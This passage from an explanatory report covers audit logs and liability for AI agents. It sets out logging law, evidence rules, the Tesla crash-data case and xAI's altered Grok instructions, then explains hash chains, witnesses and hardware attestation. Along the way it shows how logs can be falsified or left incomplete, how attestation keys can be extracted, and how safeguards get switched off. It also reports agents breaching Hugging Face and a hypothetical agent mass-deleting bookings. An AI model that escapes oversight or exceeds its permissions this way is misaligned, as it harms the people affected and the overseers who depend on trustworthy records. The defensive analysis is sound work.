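UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without the driver's constant attention. Each car must have a recorder that logs when the system starts and stops, when the driver overrides it, and when it signals the driver to take over. It also logs emergency manoeuvres, serious failures and detected collisions. Each entry includes the date, the time accurate to about a second and, where relevant, a reason. Investigators must be able to tell which version of the software was running.

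This is mainly a record of whether the person or the software was driving. It would capture a driver switching the system off, but an engineer's decision to disable a safety feature would appear, at most, as a new software version. If Uber's test car had carried such a recorder, investigators could have used it to confirm that the software was driving when the car hit Elaine Herzberg, but not to find out who disabled Volvo's emergency braking.

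Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the keeper of a car with highly or fully automated driving functions to arrange, after an accident, for third parties to receive the data they need to make or defend a claim. The retention period is normally six months, but three years if the car was in an accident. A similar rule for AI agents would let firms delete routine logs while preserving the ones that matter to a victim.

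### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, he cited the intrusion in support of the bill, which is before the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill concerns agents that people authorise to shop, post or manage accounts for them on platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers.

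CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reported that Senator Mark Warner's June discussion draft would make providers link each agent to its human operator's identity. The draft itself, which his office published as the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), is less direct. Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission, which would write rules so that platforms could verify that a request is made on a user's behalf. The government's standards institute would identify or develop ways to check an agent's identity. These measures could help a victim find out whose agent did the damage, but not who had changed its safeguards.

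The draft would also require agents to record their actions in real time and give the records to the user on request. No one else would have a right to see the records, and the user could tell the agent to delete them. Someone who runs an agent for their own use counts as its provider, so the person with the most to hide could be the one who orders the deletion. Tech Policy Press also points out that some of the technical arrangements the draft depends on do not exist yet.

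| Rule | Applies from | What it records | Would a removal appear? | How long the record lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Events relevant to risk, substantial modification and monitoring | Probably, if it is a substantial modification, but not necessarily with a name | At least six months |
| UN Regulation 157 | January 2021 | Who or what was driving, failures and collisions | Only if the driver switches off or overrides the system, or the software version changes | Until newer entries replace it, subject to national law |
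| AI AGENT Act (June draft) | Not law | The agent's actions | No | No fixed period; the user can order deletion |

### Disclosure and presumptions in Europe

The new Product Liability Directive can make a business that modifies a product liable as its manufacturer, and it also gives claimants a way to obtain records. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the evidence is hard to follow, such as a log with millions of lines, the court can also require the defendant to present it in an understandable form.

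Article 10 then shifts part of the burden of proof through presumptions, which the defendant can rebut:

- **Defect.** The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- **Causation.** If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
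- **Complex cases.** The court presumes a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

In the earlier example, a company removed the temperature limit from its boiler controls and a child was scalded. The child's family could probably make their claim plausible with medical records and a temperature reading from the hot tap. They could then ask for the software's change history. If the company refused to disclose it, the court would presume a defect. It would also presume causation, because scalding is a typical result of overheated water.

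However, a company that never recorded its changes has nothing to disclose, so it could avoid the first presumption. The Directive's preamble partly closes this gap by treating a product without legally required logging as one that breaks mandatory safety rules. A court could therefore presume that a high-risk system is defective if it lacks the logs required by Article 12 of the AI Act, so Article 12 may help injured people even though it gives them no access to logs. Article 12 will not have this effect until the Act's logging duties apply, and the preamble doesn't help where no law requires logs.

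The carrier cannot use the Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. It would have created disclosure rules and a presumption of causation for fault-based AI claims. The carrier would have to rely on national procedure, which in many European countries gives claimants much less access to an opponent's documents than American procedure does.

### Lost evidence in American courts

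American claimants can demand relevant documents and data through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. A company must preserve relevant evidence once it anticipates litigation. The logistics firm would have to start doing so when the carrier called to complain, if not earlier.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information it should have kept, and the lost information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court may do only what is necessary to cure that harm. It can go further only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. In that case, it may presume that the information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or end the case by dismissal or default judgment. In *Lopez v. Cardenas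 Markets, LLC* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada called such terminating sanctions "very severe". Allman (2024) defends the intent requirement as protection against overreacting to negligence.

Suppose the firm's software overwrites its settings history every 30 days, and nobody stops this after the carrier complains. The judge could instruct the jury to assume the lost history was unfavorable to the firm only if the manager let it disappear on purpose. If the manager forgot, the carrier could perhaps still tell the jury about the loss. The carrier would therefore have to prove the manager's intent about the history before it could use the instruction to help prove the manager's intent about the filter. Rule 37(e) also does not punish a firm that never kept a history, or whose history expired before anyone expected a claim.

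Prosecutors have stronger powers, including search warrants and grand jury subpoenas. Under *Braswell v. United States* (1988), a manager who holds a company's records cannot refuse to produce them on the grounds that doing so might be personally incriminating. Destroying records such as the log to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison, which could be much longer than the sentence for switching off the filter.

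### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. While he was bending down to look for a phone he had dropped, the car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The car sent Tesla a "snapshot" of what its systems had detected, then marked its own copy for deletion. When Benavides Leon's family and Angulo asked for the crash data, Tesla told them it had never received the complete snapshot.

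The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers, and the plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024. In October, an expert they had hired, a hacker known as greentheonly, recovered the snapshot from a copy of the memory. It took him minutes, and he also found confirmation that Tesla had received the data, Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. Tesla then admitted it had the snapshot all along.

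The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment in their favour, or at least to treat the car as defective. She refused both requests in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). She was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy it, and the plaintiffs now had it, three months before trial. She found Tesla negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and analysing the data. Thadani and Siddiqui describe testimony from a member of the Autopilot team that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. That testimony is hard to reconcile with Tesla simply failing to find the data, but it doesn't establish why anyone would have deleted it.

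In August 2025, the jury held Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

The snapshot let the jury see what the car had detected. A video reconstructed from it shows the car identifying a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, a car covers 91 feet a second, so the detections came about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee. Tesla argued that he would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

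Second, the plaintiffs could accuse Tesla of a cover-up. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) complained that three witnesses had testified only about the missing data. It said Bloom had ruled the issue irrelevant to punitive damages, but had let the plaintiffs argue that Tesla's conduct showed it knew the car was defective. The motion quotes one of the plaintiffs' experts, who told the press she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Wood Smith Henning & Berman, a law firm writing from the defence side, emphasises Tesla's marketing of Autopilot instead. Nobody can say how much of the award was due to the data, but the dispute probably made jurors trust Tesla less.

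Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensatory award, the limit would be about $129 million.

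Nobody had removed a safeguard in this case, so the snapshot supplied only the last item in the minimum record, which is what the system did. The plaintiffs obtained it because the police held a copy that Tesla did not control. Similarly, the carrier could get a record of the deletions from its own booking system, but only the logistics firm would have the history of the filter. A law could require operators to store a copy of that history with somebody else, so that access to it would depend less on luck. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to its crash data, and that he could not repeat the recovery on a car that crashed today.

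### The unauthorised change to Grok

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on the social network X. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions at about 3.15 that morning, telling it to give a particular answer on a political topic. According to Neowin, whoever made the change bypassed xAI's process for reviewing such changes, and xAI did not disclose who was responsible. Bypassing that review counts as removing a safeguard, and xAI was both Grok's developer and its operator.

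Grok's replies were public, so outsiders could check what it had written and see roughly when the replies began. They could not check whether the change really was unauthorised, which matters most for liability. An employee who acted alone would be the obvious person to blame, but a manager who had approved the change would be at least as responsible. Only xAI had the evidence, and nobody could make it disclose more without a lawsuit or an official investigation. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI also left unclear whether the same change explained comments in which Grok questioned the death toll of the Holocaust.

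Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had already given a similar explanation in February, after Grok briefly censored some sources. From then on, xAI's managers had reason to know that an employee might change Grok's instructions without proper approval. If a statute on superior responsibility covered the resulting harm, a prosecutor would want to know what the managers did about this risk between February and May.

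After the May incident, xAI promised to check changes more strictly, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish Grok's instructions on GitHub. Publication lets anyone compare successive versions, but it doesn't prove that Grok is using the published one. In July 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler, xAI blamed a software update that it said had restored outdated instructions for 16 hours, an explanation that outsiders again couldn't verify.

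## How tamper-evident logs work and what they cannot prove

xAI could have kept a perfect history of Grok's instructions, and outsiders would still have had to take its word for the contents, because a company that controls a log can usually edit it. A tamper-evident log does not prevent editing, but it lets other people detect it. The technique is much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording agents' work, traces it to a time-stamping scheme by Haber and Stornetta and to Schneier and Kelsey's later work on protecting logs on computers that an attacker might take over.

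### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same message always produces the same hash, and according to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), nobody can in practice find two different messages with the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes whether the message is one line or an entire AI model. If the logistics firm gives the carrier the hash of a file today, the carrier can check next year whether it has received the same file.

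Suppose the firm's log contains eight entries:

| Entry | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six days earlier | Report on three blocked deletions reaches the manager's inbox |
| 2 | 11.30 a.m. | 200 approval requests are waiting |
| 3 | 2.02 p.m. | Manager messages the engineer |
| 4 | 2.10 p.m. | Action filter disabled |
| 5 | 2.11 p.m. | Approval step disabled |
| 6 | 10.00 p.m. | Night supervisor signs in |
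| 7 | 1.40 a.m. | Agent starts deleting bookings |
| 8 | 1.53 a.m. | Agent stops |

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. If *H* is the hash function, then

*h*₁ = *H*(entry 1), *h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁, entry 2), and so on up to *h*₈ = *H*(*h*₇, entry 8).

If someone changes entry 5 to "approval step tested", its hash no longer matches the stored *h*₅. Updating *h*₅ to match makes *h*₆ wrong, and correcting *h*₆ means recomputing *h*₇ and *h*₈ too. Deleting the entry also breaks the chain, because *h*₆ depends on the missing *h*₅.

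However, an engineer with full access could recalculate all four hashes in a fraction of a second, and the forged chain would pass every check. The forgery can be detected only if somebody outside the firm has an earlier copy of a hash that covers entry 5. If the carrier's insurer received *h*₈ at 2 a.m., the firm can no longer change any of the eight entries unnoticed. If the last hash to leave the firm was *h*₄, the firm can rewrite everything after 2.10 p.m. For this reason *aiAuthZ* (2026), a permission system for AI agents, lets operators copy the latest hash to outside storage.

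### Proving one entry without showing the rest

To check entry 5 against *h*₈, the carrier needs every entry after it, which could mean millions of entries about other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs. The firm first hashes each entry separately, giving *L*₁ to *L*₈. It then hashes *L*₁ with *L*₂, *L*₃ with *L*₄ and so on, and repeats this with the results until one hash is left, called the root:

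root = *H*(*L*₁₋₄, *L*₅₋₈), where *L*₅₋₈ = *H*(*L*₅₋₆, *L*₇₋₈) and *L*₅₋₆ = *H*(*L*₅, *L*₆).

To prove that entry 5 is in the log, the firm gives the carrier the entry and three hashes, *L*₆, *L*₇₋₈ and *L*₁₋₄. The carrier hashes the entry to get *L*₅, combines it with *L*₆, then with *L*₇₋₈, then with *L*₁₋₄, and compares the result with the root it already has. If the firm has changed even one letter of the entry, the result won't match the root. If the firm has deleted the entry, the three entries after it move up one place, which also changes the root. The carrier learns nothing about the other seven entries except these three hashes.

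Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof that an entry is in it. For a million entries, the proof needs about log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach found that for a log of 80 million events, a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one event was present, while their tree needed 3 kilobytes.

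The proof also proves the entry's position in the log. If the firm discloses entries 4 and 6 but not 5, the carrier knows that an entry is missing and can ask a court to order the firm to disclose it.

### Checkpoints and witnesses

A checkpoint is a short statement of how many entries a log contains and what its root is, signed with the operator's digital key. Only the holder of the key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it. An operator that has signed a checkpoint for eight entries cannot later say there were only seven, unless it claims that somebody stole its key.

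Checkpoints also let outsiders confirm that the firm has only added entries to a log. Suppose the firm signed one checkpoint at 2.10 p.m., when the log had four entries and its root was *L*₁₋₄, and another at 2 a.m. for all eight. The firm can prove that the later log contains the earlier one by supplying a single hash, *L*₅₋₈, which outsiders can combine with the old root to check that the result matches the new root. But somebody has to ask for this proof. Crosby and Wallach point out that if an operator knows nobody will check a particular entry or checkpoint, it can tamper without being caught.

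The operator could also keep two logs, showing its insurer the true version and giving the carrier one in which entry 5 reads "approval step tested". Each version is internally consistent and carries a valid signature, so neither recipient can detect the deception alone. If they compared checkpoints, they would have two signed statements that cannot both be true. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) proposes leaving this comparison to a witness, an outside party that stores the last checkpoint it saw and accepts a new one only with proof that the new log just adds entries to the old one. The witness doesn't have to read any entries.

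Recipients can require signatures from several witnesses. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) describes a system in which nobody accepts a statement until a diverse group of witnesses has signed it. Suppose everyone in the haulage business requires signatures from four of the same five witnesses. Two conflicting checkpoints would need eight signatures, so at least 4 + 4 − 5 = 3 witnesses would have to sign both. This works only if everybody relies on the same group. A contributor to the mailing list for Sigsum, one such system, notes that if two parties trust entirely different witnesses, the two could see different versions of the log without anyone noticing.

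Websites already depend on this technology through Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to confirm a site's identity. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft of the current standard, treats a log operator's failure to prove that it included a promised certificate as evidence that the log malfunctioned. A court could reason similarly about an AI operator that signed a checkpoint for eight entries and can produce only seven. The carrier would know that an entry had existed and roughly when the operator lost it, but American courts would still want proof of intent before imposing their harshest sanctions.

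### What tamper evidence costs

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested the layers separately. They edited, deleted or swapped entries at ten places in a 10,000-entry log and created competing versions of it. The table gives the share of attempts that each set-up detected.

| Tampering | Hash chain only | Chain and tree | Chain, tree and roots published outside |
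|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain did not detect changes to the final entry, because no later hash depended on it. The hash tree detected them because the system had already stored a hash of that entry. This would not help against someone who could also rewrite the stored hashes.

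The full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Logging a million actions would therefore take 48 seconds and about half a gigabyte. The system published the roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Publishing one root for every 100 events would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network.

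Publishing a root for every 100 entries suits a busy agent's log but is too slow for a log of safeguard changes. A firm that makes ten changes a day would take ten days to fill a batch, and could rewrite the entries until it published the root. It should instead publish a root after every change, which would mean 3,650 roots a year and cost about $8 at the same fees.

### Fingerprints and two-person changes

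A log entry recording that the filter was on is of little use unless someone can connect it to the system that was running. Hashes help here too, because a file's hash works as its fingerprint. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format that lists the hashes of a model's weights, configuration files and other parts under one signature. If somebody retrains the model to stop refusing requests, the new weights no longer match the signed hashes.

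Hashing a large model's weights to fingerprint it takes time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing a model with 1.6 billion parameters, small by current standards, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Their fastest method on a graphics chip was usually 11 to 269 times faster, depending on the model and hash function. An operator can also hash the weights once, at startup, and reuse the result.

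But a fingerprint of the weights would not have changed when the logistics firm's engineer switched off the filter and the approval step, since both were outside the model. The firm would also need to fingerprint its settings, including permissions and approval rules, and keep a readable copy of them, because two different hashes prove that something changed but not whether someone removed a safeguard or corrected a typing error. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, finds a similar gap in American draft guidance on documenting AI, which covers models and datasets but leaves whole systems for later.

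Outsiders have some ways to check a model without seeing its files. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes asking a service many short questions and comparing the pattern of its one-token answers with that of a trusted copy. This might reveal a substituted model, but not a disabled action filter that doesn't affect those answers. Mathematical proofs of which model produced an answer are far too slow. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2. Even at 100 seconds per token, proving a 500-token answer would take about 14 hours.

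A firm can connect a change with people by requiring two signatures. The engineer signs a request to disable the filter, a second person signs the same request, and the settings software blocks the change until it has both. Each signature should cover the exact change and how long it will last, so that nobody can reuse the approval for something else. The software that records approvals should also be outside the agent's control.

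Zhao illustrates why with an invented firm whose agent emails a document to a journalist. The agent's chat window recorded that a user had confirmed the email. But the firm's policy required an approval from a separate server for that recipient and attachment, and the server had none. Zhao concludes that the email broke the policy, although the user may well have wanted to send it.

At the logistics firm, the second signature should come from someone other than the manager who gave the order or anyone who reports to that manager. Otherwise the rule would only add a second person following the same order.

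### Hardware attestation

A fingerprint in a log is still the operator's own claim about what it ran. Hardware attestation replaces that claim with a statement signed by a chip, or by the cloud platform that controls it. The program runs in a protected part of the computer called a trusted execution environment, and the process has three steps:

1. When the program loads, the hardware takes its hash.
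2. When the program produces an answer, the hardware signs a statement containing that hash and a hash of the answer.
3. The recipient checks the signature and compares the program's hash with that of the published code.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove that an agent's answers passed through a particular safety filter. The filter's code has to be public, but the agent behind it can stay secret. In tests, the check detected an altered line of the filter's code in all ten trials and caught all 100 altered answers.

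The protection slowed the system by 34% on average, and each signed statement took about a tenth of a second. Hosting cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a basic machine. That is about $1,700 a year instead of $91, which a logistics firm could easily afford.

Attestation could help block unchecked commands as well as supply evidence after an accident. If the action filter ran in protected hardware, the other carrier's booking system could reject any command without a fresh statement that the filter had checked it, so the agent couldn't use that system with the filter switched off.

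Proof that a filter ran does not show that the filter worked. One filter that Jin and colleagues used recognised only 54% of unsafe content, and an operator who can read a filter's code can look for ways round it. The statement also does not identify the model unless the hardware has hashed the model too, as *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the model at startup and refers to that hash in later statements.

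This kind of proof is also not always available. *Beyond Training* finds that Google and Amazon sell protected hardware but don't offer the proof through their main services for renting AI models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that attestation on AI chips needs more research before regulators could depend on it.

Researchers have also broken some of the hardware. Two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, extract secrets from protected systems using a device attached to the computer's memory. SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail can extract the keys that sign attestations. An operator with those keys could run an AI system without the protections its attestations describe. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) says a proper repair requires changes to the processor. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*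 (2026) describes extracting a root secret from one generation of AMD server chips using software alone.

*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack physically. Attestation is therefore more convincing when an operator rents hardware from a cloud company than when it owns the machine. An operator that wanted to hide a disabled safeguard could open its own computer but would have trouble getting physical access to one in Amazon's data centres.

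### Missing and false entries

Tamper evidence protects log entries only after they are written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the records kept by a coding agent's harness, the software that runs the model and records what the model does. They then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed its checks in all 28 runs.

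Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, another widely used harness, left out the model's commands when it rejected them because of their format. This affected 19 of 28 runs with one model. If a harness left out blocked deletions in the same way, the record would lack the best evidence that the logistics firm's manager had a warning.

Careful reading is an unreliable way to find altered records. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked people and AI models to identify the altered ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, caught 37%. The AI model that caught the most also wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered records.

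A second record, written by software outside the harness, worked much better. It covered the messages between the harness and the model, as well as the programs and files the agent used. Comparing it with the harness's own records exposed all 28 falsified runs. In a later test, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

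Zhao gives a short proof that an operator's log cannot be enough by itself. Suppose the logistics firm claims that a dispatcher approved every deletion. The log would look the same if that were true as it would if the agent had also made an unapproved deletion and the firm had left it out. Disproving the claim takes only one deletion in the carrier's own records, provided that the list of approvals is complete and contains none for it. If part of that list is lost, Zhao would call the question undecidable, because the approval might have been in the missing part.

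The carrier's booking system can serve as the second record of the deletions. The second record of the firm's settings would have to come from the company that hosts the agent or from a separate settings service.

False entries are harder to detect when only one person knows the truth. An engineer could write that the filter was "redundant" while knowing what it had blocked, and the log would preserve the lie. The entry can still help an opponent because nobody can revise it. If the firm later says it disabled the filter for an urgent repair, the carrier can point to the original reason.

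Shared accounts can also make it unclear who took an action. In another of Zhao's examples, a mail server recorded four emails from an account, but the agent's log contained only three. Neither record showed whether the agent or a person using the same account sent the fourth. Giving every person and agent a separate account is cheap and would prevent much of this uncertainty.

A log also covers only the copies of a system that are connected to it. An employee could copy an open-weight model to a laptop, remove its safeguards and run it there while the firm's log remained complete and accurate. Attestation would not expose the copy, because it identifies only what the attested machine is running. Outside systems could refuse commands from unattested agents, but that would not stop the employee from using the copy to write malicious code or draft a fraudulent letter.

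### What a log can prove about knowledge

Even the best log cannot prove everything a charge of recklessness requires, because it can show that someone opened a report but not that they read it. Zhao notes that even a properly recorded approval does not show what the approver understood. The European Union's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to understand the systems' limits and to stay aware of the human tendency to trust machines too much, but a list of approvals is not evidence of either.

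A better approval screen could narrow this gap. Before the filter is disabled, the screen could show that it blocked three mass deletions in the past month and include a field for the approver to explain what would prevent such deletions once it is off. An answer such as "a dispatcher will check each deletion" would be fairly good evidence that the approver had understood the danger. An answer of "OK" would not show this, though it might help to prove negligence.

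Timing also provides some evidence. If a dispatcher approved 200 requests in four minutes, or one every 1.2 seconds, no court would believe the dispatcher had read them. The timing would help the manager argue that removing the approval step made no difference, but it would hurt the firm if it had told customers that a person checked every action.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A useful log contains names, messages and business methods, so operators have legitimate reasons not to hand over all of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the contents encrypted and separate from the hashes, with a different key for each event. An operator can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand, and the auditor can confirm that those three are genuine without reading the others. But if a court orders the operator to hand over the key used to derive a batch of event keys, the auditor can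 read the entire batch.

Hashes can also leak secrets. An outsider who suspects that an entry reads "approval step disabled" can hash those words and check whether the result matches the entry's hash. Operators can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it and keeping that number secret until they disclose the entry.

An operator can delete personal data even when its log exposes every deletion. In the *aiAuthZ* system, the chain covers a hash of the contents rather than the contents themselves, so the operator can erase old contents and keep the hash, the decision and its outcome, and the chain still passes its checks. It is uncertain whether this satisfies European data-protection law. Bindschaedler and colleagues say it depends on the jurisdiction, how long the operator keeps the data and whether what remains can be linked to a person. The danger for a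 claimant is that an operator erases the manager's message before anyone sues and keeps only proof that a message existed.

Their system also leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly to protect developers' intellectual property. This omits useful evidence, since OpenAI found that a monitor reading its agents' reasoning would have triggered an alert before the agents breached Hugging Face.

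### Who should keep the log

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) observes that an operator who keeps a tamper-evident log entirely on its own systems is still someone others have to trust. The alternatives have weaknesses of their own:

| Keeper | Main advantages | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Has the fullest record, including settings and internal messages; no secrets leave the firm | Can omit entries, lose the file or rewrite anything added since the last outside checkpoint |
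| The developer | Already receives the requests sent to a rented model; the operator cannot alter its copy | Has no view of safeguards on the operator's systems or of downloaded open-weight models; may be a defendant itself |
| A third party, such as an auditor or records service | Usually has no stake in the dispute; its copy survives the operator's bankruptcy | Receives only what the operator sends; costs money and may depend on the operator's fees; is a target for thieves |

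The developer's copy can be very good evidence of what a model received and wrote. Dai and colleagues retrieved a model provider's records of 708 calls and found that all matched their outside record exactly. But in the logistics firm's case, the developer would like to prove that its customer disabled the safeguards, so the carrier and the firm would both have reason to want another copy.

Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend publishing a log's root hashes on a blockchain mainly for parties who have not agreed in advance on someone to trust, such as the firm and a carrier it has never dealt with. Someone must still keep the log, because the blockchain holds only the hashes. If the firm loses the log, the carrier can prove that a log existed but not what was in it.

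In a sensible arrangement, the operator would keep the detailed record of the agent's activity, send checkpoints to witnesses, and deposit an encrypted copy of the settings history with a third party. If each entry takes 512 bytes, ten changes a day add up to less than 2 megabytes a year. The third party should also be able to decrypt its copy under a court order, since otherwise the operator could make it useless by losing the key.

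The deposit should come before the change. If the settings software will not disable a safeguard until the third party has returned a signed receipt, the engineer cannot use it to switch off the filter without leaving a record. Changes that switch a safeguard back on should not have to wait for a receipt, because an outage at the third party would otherwise keep a dangerous system running. An engineer with enough access could still bypass the settings software, but would then struggle to explain the change as a routine adjustment in a busy week.
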